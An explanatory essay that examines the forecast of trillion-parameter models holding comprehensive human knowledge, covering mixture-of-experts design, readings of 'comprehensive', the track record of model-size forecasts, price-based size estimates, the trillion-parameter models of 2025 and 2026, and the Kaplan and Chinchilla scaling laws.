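# When private organisations will build trillion-parameter models that hold most human knowledge

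## What the forecast claims, and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Kimi and most other chat assistants, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. What a model does depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and for several years the parameter count was the usual measure of progress. *Trillions of Parameters*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the count from 110 million in BERT, a 2018 model, to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3.

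Based on that growth, forecasters predicted that within a few years private organisations would build general models with a trillion parameters or more, and that those models would contain comprehensive human knowledge. The prediction still circulates in many wordings.

The forecast makes four claims, about the models' size, their content, who will build them and when. Any of these can be true even if the others are false. Google had a 1.6 trillion-parameter model called Switch in 2021, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Smaller chips bigger packages even bigger headaches*. That was well over a year before ChatGPT existed, and long before anyone could seriously debate whether a model held most human knowledge.

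Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a useful example for explaining the terms because Moonshot published the model's parameters and a detailed account of its training. K2 is no longer a leading model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes its successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How training sets the parameters

Lecture slides in Stanford NLP's *WWK Understanding and Intelligence 2025* (2025) define parameters as "floating point numbers in big neural net". A single parameter has no label or meaning of its own. The model turns the input text into numbers, combines them with its parameters layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text a model handles, on average about three quarters of an English word.

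Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, starts from random parameters. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict each next token, and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the right token more likely, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more text. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and knowledge-rich writing, in batches of 67 million tokens, which comes to about 230,000 rounds of adjustment.

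The model learns facts only as a by-product of learning to predict text. If it can complete "The capital of Mongolia is" after training, that is because the right word helped to predict text often enough to have a lasting effect on the parameters. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall in this way, without looking anything up. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches text from a search engine or database and gives it to the model with the question.

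Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers, reasons and uses tools, usually with far less text than pre-training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which the South Korean company SK Telecom used about 8.2 trillion of 8.5 trillion tokens in pre-training. For Kimi K2, the Kimi Team first trained on examples of good answers and successful tool use. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement page offers downloads of the model before post-training (Kimi-K2-Base) and after it (Kimi-K2-Instruct).

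Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication. In one set of small trials that the Kimi Team ran to settle K2's design, the computation ranged from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Why one model has two sizes

A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model with 72 billion parameters.

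K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. All but one of its 61 layers contain 384 separate blocks of parameters, the "experts". For each token a small selector scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The others do nothing for that token. K2 therefore has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones, about 3% of the total. (The word "expert" misleads a little. Nobody assigns law to one block and botany to another; whatever division of labour there is arises in training.)

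The arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, so a company can build a trillion-parameter model without using every parameter for each token. A dense model of K2's total size would do roughly 32 times as much arithmetic per token. When the Kimi Team added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, predictions improved for the same compute, even though this left a larger share of the experts idle. A design that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute as one that used one in 48 to reach the same quality of prediction.

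Comparisons of size therefore depend on which parameters are counted. K2 is 54% larger than DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design it follows, in total parameters, but about an eighth smaller in active ones. Raschka (2026) gives another example in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, two models from the company Z.ai, the total doubled from 355 to 744 billion while the active count rose from 32 to 40 billion.

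Total parameter count is a better measure than active parameter count for a forecast about knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested a large collection of models on 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for about 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

### Tests for size, builder and date

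The size claim is the simplest to test, by counting whether a model has at least a trillion parameters in total. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download. A closed model is available only through its maker's service, and the maker usually doesn't disclose its size. Li estimates closed models' sizes from how many obscure facts they can recall, but the 90% interval spans a factor of about three in either direction, so an estimate of 1.5 trillion is consistent with a true size anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5 trillion. The only other evidence is what the maker says, such as the figure of 6 trillion that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* repeats for a model that Musk's company xAI had yet to release.

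Passing a trillion parameters shows only that a model is big. The threshold is a round number, and *Trillions of Parameters* finds "nothing magical about the number of zeros". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in The Decoder's *Large language models*, comparing the race for parameters to the chip industry's old race for clock speed, which hardly matters in today's phones although their chips are far more powerful.

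A builder counts as private if a private organisation decides on the training run and owns the result. Moonshot clearly meets this test. SK Telecom is a harder case because, although it is a private company, it built A.X K2 under a South Korean government programme. If the company chose the design and keeps the model, it seems fair to count it as private and note the state's help. "Private" should also not be taken to mean "secret", since the parameters of Moonshot's K2 are public.

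The date claim needs a start date and a deadline, and most versions have neither. Future Timeline reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected further orders-of-magnitude leaps in "model training sizes" over the next few years. That could mean parameters or compute, and the few years have no stated end. By contrast, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site, specifies a size, a model type and a deadline of 1 January 2026, so anyone can check the outcome. The 35 people who answered put the chance at 28%.

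If a forecast says only "a few years", five years from publication is a generous deadline. By then, a single model must meet all three of the other claims. It is not enough for one company to build a huge model and another to build a knowledgeable one. A forecast made after Switch gets no credit for the size claim, which had already come true.

### Three readings of "comprehensive"

The content claim is where most of the confusion sits, because "comprehensive human knowledge" can mean at least three things.

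On the exposure reading, the model has been trained on most of the text available for training. The test compares the amount of text used with an estimate of the total available.

On the recall reading, a model holds most human knowledge if it can produce most recorded facts from its parameters. To test this, evaluators draw facts from a large catalogue and ask the model for them with retrieval switched off. The result depends heavily on how they choose the facts, because the facts people often ask about are mostly famous, while a random draw also includes obscure ones, such as facts about village bridges and minor journals. The forecaster should also set a pass mark in advance, which must be at least half to count as "most".

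The expert reading means that the model can answer most questions that a specialist in the relevant field could answer. The test gives the model and the specialists the same questions. Its designers must specify whether both may look things up, since specialists do so constantly at work.

A model can be exposed to a fact in training and still fail to recall it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If the correct date was on one web page in the training text, the model was exposed to it but did not recall it. Training on that page would have been one adjustment out of hundreds of thousands, moving the model's parameters very slightly towards the right answer, while the other adjustments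 moved the same parameters for other reasons.

It is unknown whether DeepSeek's training text contained the date, so the birthday only illustrates the gap. An experiment by the Kimi Team comes closer to demonstrating it. The team trained a partly trained copy of K2 further on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested each version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% correct. Ten passes over one rewording gave 27.39%, and one pass over ten rewordings gave 28.94%. The rewordings were meant to preserve the facts of the original, and the team checked whether they did. If the checks worked, the original text also contained the facts behind the additional right answers, but ten passes over it did not enable the model to give those answers. The team writes that a single pass is "insufficient for comprehensive knowledge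 absorption".

Repetition across the training text matters for the same reason. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found both a correlation and a causal link between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of training documents that mention the people, places and things in the question and its answer. The "long tail" is the many facts that appear only a few times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that scaling has raised average performance, but failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge.

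Even a large training text omits some facts, and statistics can help estimate how many. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a newly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Statisticians use the share of items that appear only once to estimate how much a sample has missed, because when many facts appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model can avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but it still lacks the correct date.

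Recall and expert performance also do not always go together, as the Kimi Team's comparison of four models before post-training shows. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | mixture-of-experts | 1,043 billion | 32 billion | 87.8% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 37 billion | 87.1% | 26.5% |
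| Llama 4 Maverick | mixture-of-experts | 400 billion | 17 billion | 84.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | dense | 72 billion | 72 billion | 86.1% | 10.3% |

The smallest model scores within two points of K2 on the exam but 25 points below it on recall. Each maker chose its own training text, so the models differ in more than size. K2's 35% doesn't mean that it knows a third of all facts, because SimpleQA uses questions that an earlier model had got wrong. Still, a reader who saw only the MMLU column would conclude that the four models know about the same amount. An argument from high exam marks to "it contains all human knowledge" therefore switches from one reading of the claim to another.

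### The conclusion people draw about applications

The forecast often comes with advice against working on the application layer, which is the software people build around a general model to make it useful for a particular job. An example is a program that drafts replies to insurance claims from a firm's own files. The argument is that this work will soon be worthless if a model that knows everything is only a few years away.

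Moonshot AI came close to this when it launched K2. It told users to give the model their tools and describe the task, adding that "You don't have to write any complex workflow for agentic applications" (agentic means that the model acts through tools over many steps). But Moonshot also acknowledged, at the foot of the same page, that K2 does worse at building a complete software project from a single prompt than it does within an agentic framework. Such a framework is a harness, the code that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and an order of steps. So part of the application layer was still useful at launch.

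The inference needs premises that the forecast does not contain. One is that applications mainly supply knowledge that a general model will absorb. Forrester's *Lost in the AI haze is a simple idea* denies this for a large class of cases. It argues that bank accounts, insurance policies and company payrolls will not end up in public models because their owners will not hand them over. This is a consultancy's opinion, and it does not apply to products that merely repackage public information, but it identifies recorded knowledge that web text does not include.

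The argument also assumes that the stronger model will do as well alone as it would with the application around it. Comparing the new model with an application built on an older model proves little, because the application's builder can usually switch to the new model too. Checking whether the assumption has held in practice requires evidence beyond parameter counts.

Whether to build a tool also depends on how soon a model will replace it. A tool that takes three months to build and earns back its cost in the following six is worth building even if a model due in two years will replace it completely.

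## How forecasts of model size turned out

Most forecasts of model size are made by plotting the parameter counts of past models against their release dates, on a scale where each step up means ten times as many parameters, and extending a straight line through the points a few years ahead. The method is quick because it needs no theory of why models grow, but without one it can't account for changes in the causes of growth, and several of these changed in 2022 and 2023.

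### Drawing the line

In August 2021, the American chip company Cerebras presented a typical set of data points at the Hot Chips conference. Its slides (Cerebras, 2021) start with BERT in 2018, continue through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Google's T5 (11 billion) in 2019, and end with GPT-3 and a Microsoft model of one trillion. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told VentureBeat (2021) that models had grown a thousandfold in two years and that their need for compute had grown even more.

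At that pace, counting from GPT-3's release in June 2020, a model would have 100 trillion parameters by spring 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size, but *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion. That is about ten times the size of GPT-3, after two years and nine months. At this slower pace, again counting from GPT-3, a model would have 100 trillion parameters around the start of 2028. The forecast date therefore changes by almost six years depending on which models are included, and nothing in the method favours one choice over the other.

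Cost gave some reason to distrust the steeper line even in 2021. A Wired article from that August, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, put the cost of the largest models then at many millions of dollars. Another thousandfold increase in compute would have raised the cost to billions two years later, minus any savings from better chips.

Such charts also mix two kinds of model. GPT-3 is dense, while Google's Switch and Wu Dao 2.0 are mixture-of-experts models, in which extra parameters require much less computation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters. A chart of all three shows a tenfold jump in size within a year of GPT-3, but much of that jump comes from the change in design.

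### The hundred-trillion forecasts

Feldman made the best-known of these forecasts in the Wired article. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," he said, adding that it would take several years. GPT-4 appeared nineteen months later, reportedly with less than 2% of that number. Altman later contradicted the figure when asked about it.

Feldman was repeating what he had heard in a conversation, and he had a commercial reason to find large numbers plausible. His company, Cerebras, had just announced a cluster of chips for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. It had tested the cluster with what Feldman called "synthetic parameters", because no real model of that size existed.

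A crowd of forecasters did better, at least judging by how Metaculus resolved their question. In February 2020, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* They gave it a 90% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 28 March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline.

Nobody was using a 100 trillion-parameter chatbot in March 2022. It is unclear what satisfied the question, but one Chinese project fits the date. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) describes software for training very large models on a supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. The paper reports that the software can train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second and "has the capability" to train models of 174 trillion. The model in the team's initial test had 1.93 trillion parameters, according to The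 Decoder.

A team can demonstrate this kind of capability by fitting the model into the machine's memory and running some training steps. A useful model needs far more steps; Kimi K2 took about 230,000. If a demonstration was enough to settle the question, the 90% forecast was correct as worded, but it would still have misled anyone who read it as a forecast about usable models.

The later Metaculus question closed that loophole by requiring a dense model of 100 trillion parameters. In late 2025, weeks before the deadline, the crowd forecast was still between 15% and 28%, though no company had announced such a model. Even now, the largest model with a published size has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, so the correct answer is almost certainly No. The forecast probably stayed that high because few participants had updated their answers.

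Forecasts for a single series of models were also too high. In March 2022, Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) asked how large BAAI's model would be by the end of 2023. The median prediction from 39 forecasters was 4.43 trillion parameters, and the middle half of the predictions ranged from 1.79 to 7.89 trillion. Metaculus resolved the question at 1.75 trillion, which was already the size of Wu Dao 2.0 when the question opened.

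One long-range forecast still open is Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained*, which covers models trained before 2030. Its median was about 2,080 trillion parameters in December 2024 and had dropped to between 1,000 and 1,450 trillion by late 2025. Reaching even the lower figure from 2.8 trillion would require about 360-fold growth in a little over three years, whereas the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would give about twelvefold growth. The forecasters may be allowing for another demonstration like BaGuaLu. If not, they still seem to be extrapolating from the rapid growth of 2018 to 2020.

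### The reversal of 2023 and 2024

If models had kept growing at the slower rate, the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the leading models would have had roughly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024, which Erdil rounds up to "close to 10 trillion". He found that they had become smaller instead.

The open-weight models provide the firmest evidence, because their sizes are public. The two best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense and did better than the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. For closed models, Erdil estimated around 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the typical leading model had shrunk nearly tenfold since GPT-4.

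His explanation starts from the rule of thumb that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget, a company can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more.

Until 2022 the standard advice favoured large models. It came from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which measured how prediction improves as models, text and compute grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this again and recommended far fewer parameters for a given amount of text. Their result is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test it. Laboratories that followed the new advice used the same compute to train smaller models on more data.

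Both studies looked for the best model that could be trained with a given amount of compute, and neither counted the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost mattered more once ChatGPT and GPT-4 had attracted far more users than the companies expected. If a company halves the size of its model and doubles the training text, training takes the same amount of compute, but generating each token takes half as much. The smaller model may predict slightly worse than the best one for that amount of training compute, but the saving can easily be worth it. Erdil's example is Meta's step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, in which the company kept the 70 billion-parameter size and used the additional compute to train on more text.

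Companies also learned to improve small models by distillation, which means using a large trained model to help train a smaller one, for instance by generating its training examples. Erdil thinks that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. If so, the companies had larger models than the ones customers were using, and the reversal was partly a change in what companies chose to sell.

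Reasoning models added to the pressure to keep models small. A chatbot that writes directly to the user is fast enough if it keeps up with human reading. A model that first generates ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token it shows needs to be much faster, and smaller models generate tokens faster. Erdil's last reason is synthetic data, which is training text that a model generates. Producing good synthetic text takes a lot of compute, so a company can use more compute for training without making the final model larger.

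Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. The switch to the Chinchilla advice could happen only once, and he doubted that demand would jump so suddenly again. He thought that very small models would reach their limits on hard problems, while better chips would make larger ones affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

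### Reading a model's size from its price and speed

Half of the case for the reversal depends on size estimates for closed models. Their makers keep the sizes secret, but they have to publish prices, and anyone can measure how fast the models respond, so outsiders can use price and speed to estimate size.

Price and speed are both clues to a model's size because a chip must read the parameters it is using from memory each time it generates a token, and a larger model takes longer to read. A provider can lower the cost per token by answering many customers together, so that they share each reading, but each customer then waits longer. Each model therefore has a curve of possible speeds and prices, from fast and expensive to slow and cheap.

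Erdil calculated such curves for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. He then looked for the version that matched what OpenAI was selling. GPT-4o delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second to each user and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, its predecessor, reached at most 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

By a rough calculation, a server with eight H200s costs $24 an hour, at $3 an hour per chip. To earn that back at $10 per million tokens, it must generate 2.4 million tokens an hour, or about 670 a second. That is enough for only six users at 110 tokens a second each. Erdil concluded that OpenAI needed a model much smaller than GPT-4 to exceed 100 tokens a second comfortably. He estimated it at an eighth of the size, around 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor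 of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

The largest unknown is the profit margin. If OpenAI charged far more than its costs, its model was smaller than estimated. The margin matters even more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. With very efficient software, Anthropic could perhaps have served a model as large as the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil estimates 400 billion parameters mainly by assuming that Anthropic wanted a healthy profit.

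Li's method, which estimates size from the facts a model recalls, gives 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o. Given the stated errors of both methods, their ranges overlap only between about 240 and 400 billion. Any size in that overlap is well below GPT-4's reported size, so the reversal still holds, although GPT-4o's exact size is uncertain.

Recent open-weight models can be used to check the price method because their sizes are known. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $0.90 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at $0.18. The two have almost the same number of active parameters, 40 and 42 billion, but the cheaper MiMo-V2.6-Pro has more parameters in total, so ranking them by price would have put them in the wrong order.

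Speed can be just as misleading about a model's size when the chips change. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and generates about 400 tokens a second on the company's own chips, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). On a newer chip it reaches 2,200. It costs $3 per million output tokens, less than a third of GPT-4o's price in 2024, although it has about five times the parameters that Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. The 2024 curves would have implied that Ergo was very small. The method works best for comparing models from one company, on one generation of chips, at about the same time.

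### The trillion-parameter models of 2025 and 2026

Among models with published sizes, growth resumed in the summer of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 12 July, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)*. Alibaba followed in September with Qwen3-Max, which the Bulgarian business paper Banker reported at one trillion parameters. For 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* gives dates and sizes for many of the open-weight models, and a news agency report on the Kimi K3 launch, carried by NDTV, adds one from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The first European entry was Mistral's Large 4, with one trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

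| Model | Builder | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Kimi Team; Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1 trillion | not stated | Banker |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | SemiAnalysis |
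| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | by July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | not stated | NDTV |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | by November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Artificial Analysis |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | by November 2026 | 1 trillion | 42 billion | Artificial Analysis |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Franzen |
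| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | ABC Money |

Most of these numbers come from the builders, but anyone can check an open-weight model's total parameter count from the size of the download. For example, eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the size of Ergo's full-precision version as 2.22 terabytes. That version stores each parameter in two bytes, so it has about 1.11 trillion parameters, as Amazon claims.

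The table supports Erdil's general expectation that models would stop shrinking. His 80% forecast is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't disclose the sizes of GPT-5 or Claude 4, the models he had in mind. The early 2025 models with public sizes were smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. No open-weight model clearly exceeded GPT-4's reported size until Kimi K3 in July 2026, about a year after the date Erdil had in mind.

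Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 93% chance of yes to the question *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* The market was still open in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release, and their forecast can't be checked unless OpenAI publishes the parameter count or someone leaks it.

Erdil gave a 60% chance that models would grow less than tenfold by about 2028, and that forecast is on course so far. Kimi K3 is only about 1.5 times as large as GPT-4 was said to be, though it came out forty months later. If models had kept growing at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest would have had nearly 30 trillion parameters by then. But K3 is about seven times as large as Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was the biggest model Erdil listed in December 2024. A trend line from Llama 3.1 to K3 would again be steep, and it would be as poor a guide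 to future sizes as the line from 2018 to 2020.

These models grew mainly in total parameters. In 2020, GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many but uses 104 billion per token. The pressures Erdil describes, for cheap answers and fast reasoning, still seem to apply, but they act mostly on the active parameters because idle experts add little to the cost of an answer.

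More parameters also don't reliably make a model better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, leads the large open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, with a score of 341. But Alibaba's 2.4 trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 scores 318, while the company's 180 billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320. A company that can match its large model with one a thirteenth of the size has less reason to build an even larger one next year, and extending past sizes in a straight line leaves this out.

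In November 2025, when K2 was the largest open-weight model, traders on Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) put a 54% chance on an open-weight model of at least 2.5 trillion parameters by the end of June. The largest on 30 June appears to have had 1.6 trillion. Moonshot launched the 2.8 trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), but did not release the weights at first. They were public by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. The forecast missed its deadline by less than four weeks, which made it a much better guide than one that was wrong by a factor of fifty. However, only three people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion.

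The opposite risk is believing that a model exists because the story sounds likely. Franzen describes a joke about an enormous Mistral model, "Le Chaton Fat", that spread online in June 2026 with fake benchmark charts. Some versions gave it more than 30 trillion parameters. The real model, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October that its weights had been released, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

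### Announced sizes: Grok and others

AI companies know more about their own plans than outsiders do, so their announcements ought to be better forecasts than extrapolations from past trends. Elon Musk's announcements about Grok, the model built by his company xAI, are a good test because they include numbers and dates.

In November 2025 Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would launch in early 2026, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Musk announces a 6 Trillion parameter Grok 5 will arrive very soon*. On 8 April 2026 he posted a list of seven models in training at once, reproduced in alby13's *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (2026): an image and video model, two language models of 1 trillion parameters, two of 1.5 trillion, one of 6 trillion and one of 10 trillion. By May xAI's roadmap listed Grok 5 at 10 trillion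 parameters, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026).

The models that followed were much smaller. Grok 4.5 had shipped by August, and iXBT's *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, a Russian news report, repeats an outside researcher's figure of about 1.5 trillion parameters for it. Musk gave 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, and The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* expected it around 12 September. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, he was still preparing Grok 4.8 for release and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". A year after the original announcement, neither the 6 trillion nor the 10 trillion-parameter model had come out, and the date for Grok 5 had slipped by about a year.

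Even the sizes of finished Grok models are uncertain. The November 2025 announcement implies that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a new 1.5 trillion-parameter model was about three times the size of the one then in use, which would therefore have about 500 billion. Both figures could be right if xAI had moved its customers to a smaller model in the meantime, as OpenAI apparently did after GPT-4, but nobody outside xAI can check this.

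Other builders' plans deserve similar caution. According to the agency report on Kimi K3, the Chinese company MiniMax was developing a 2.7 trillion-parameter model that could appear as early as the third quarter of 2026. The largest MiniMax model on SemiAnalysis's list, which runs to late October, has 428 billion parameters. The larger model may be late, but a company can also drop a model it has announced if it finds a smaller one nearly as good.

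### Companies and public builders

The forecast has held up well on who would build trillion-parameter models. Every builder in the table is a company, as are the other leading entries in the Artificial Analysis comparison and everyone on SemiAnalysis's list, including Tencent, Z.ai, Meta and OpenAI.

In 2021, anyone extrapolating from recent models could have expected public institutions to lead in model size. The largest published language model at the time, Wu Dao 2.0, came from BAAI, a state-backed research institute. BaGuaLu came from Tsinghua University and BAAI, and used a Chinese national supercomputer. But Wu Dao had no larger successor by the end of 2023, and BaGuaLu remained a demonstration of what the supercomputer could do.

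Public projects elsewhere have built smaller models. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of Kimi K2's total. An international group of laboratories and universities named itself the Trillion Parameter Consortium in 2023, but companies built all the trillion-parameter models on these lists.

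A shortage of hardware is only part of the reason. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, a number that a large national computing centre could also assemble. Amazon says it built the infrastructure behind Ergo from scratch in eleven months. The stronger reason is probably that a university has few customers to share the large cost of running a trillion-parameter model. A company can earn back the cost of a large model by selling access to it. Even a free model can make money if it brings customers to the company's servers, which is how eTeknix explains Amazon's decision to give Ergo away.

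Companies can still restrict how others use a model after they publish its parameters. Amazon's licence restricts resale of Ergo by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, and Mistral wrote its own licence for Large 4. Governments are involved too. Mistral gave public authorities access to its model for testing before the release, and South Korea supported SK Telecom's A.X K2. In each case, though, a company decided what to build and on what terms others may use it. Adding closed models to the table would strengthen the pattern, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also companies.

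## The computing power a trillion-parameter model takes

A company can estimate in advance how much compute a training run will need with the formula C ≈ 6ND, which expresses the rule of thumb that Erdil used. C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the layers, calculating how each layer's parameters should change and what correction to pass to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward one, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, for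 a total of six.

The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this work because their passages were only 1,024 tokens long, but the omission matters more for a model trained on very long documents.

### How the advice on model size changed

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between parameters and text. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and measured each model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. The loss fell along smooth curves, and when there was plenty of text, doubling the parameters reduced it by about 5%.

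"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded from these curves that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the amount of text only as the 0.27 power. A company with ten times the compute should therefore build a model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text.

This advice makes the 2021 forecasts of hundred-trillion-parameter models easier to understand. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. If a company scaled it up by Kaplan's exponents, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of 13 trillion parameters on only 1.5 trillion tokens. A hundred times as much compute would train a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters.

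*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured this again with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. One of its three methods fixed a compute budget, used it to train models of different sizes, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The smallest models had too few parameters to benefit from all the text, and the largest used up the budget before they had seen enough of it, so the best size lay in between. Across nine budgets, the best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49, and the other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and the amount of text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

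The team tested this result with the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They used the same 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for this run, so it is accurate to about 2%.) Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than both Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

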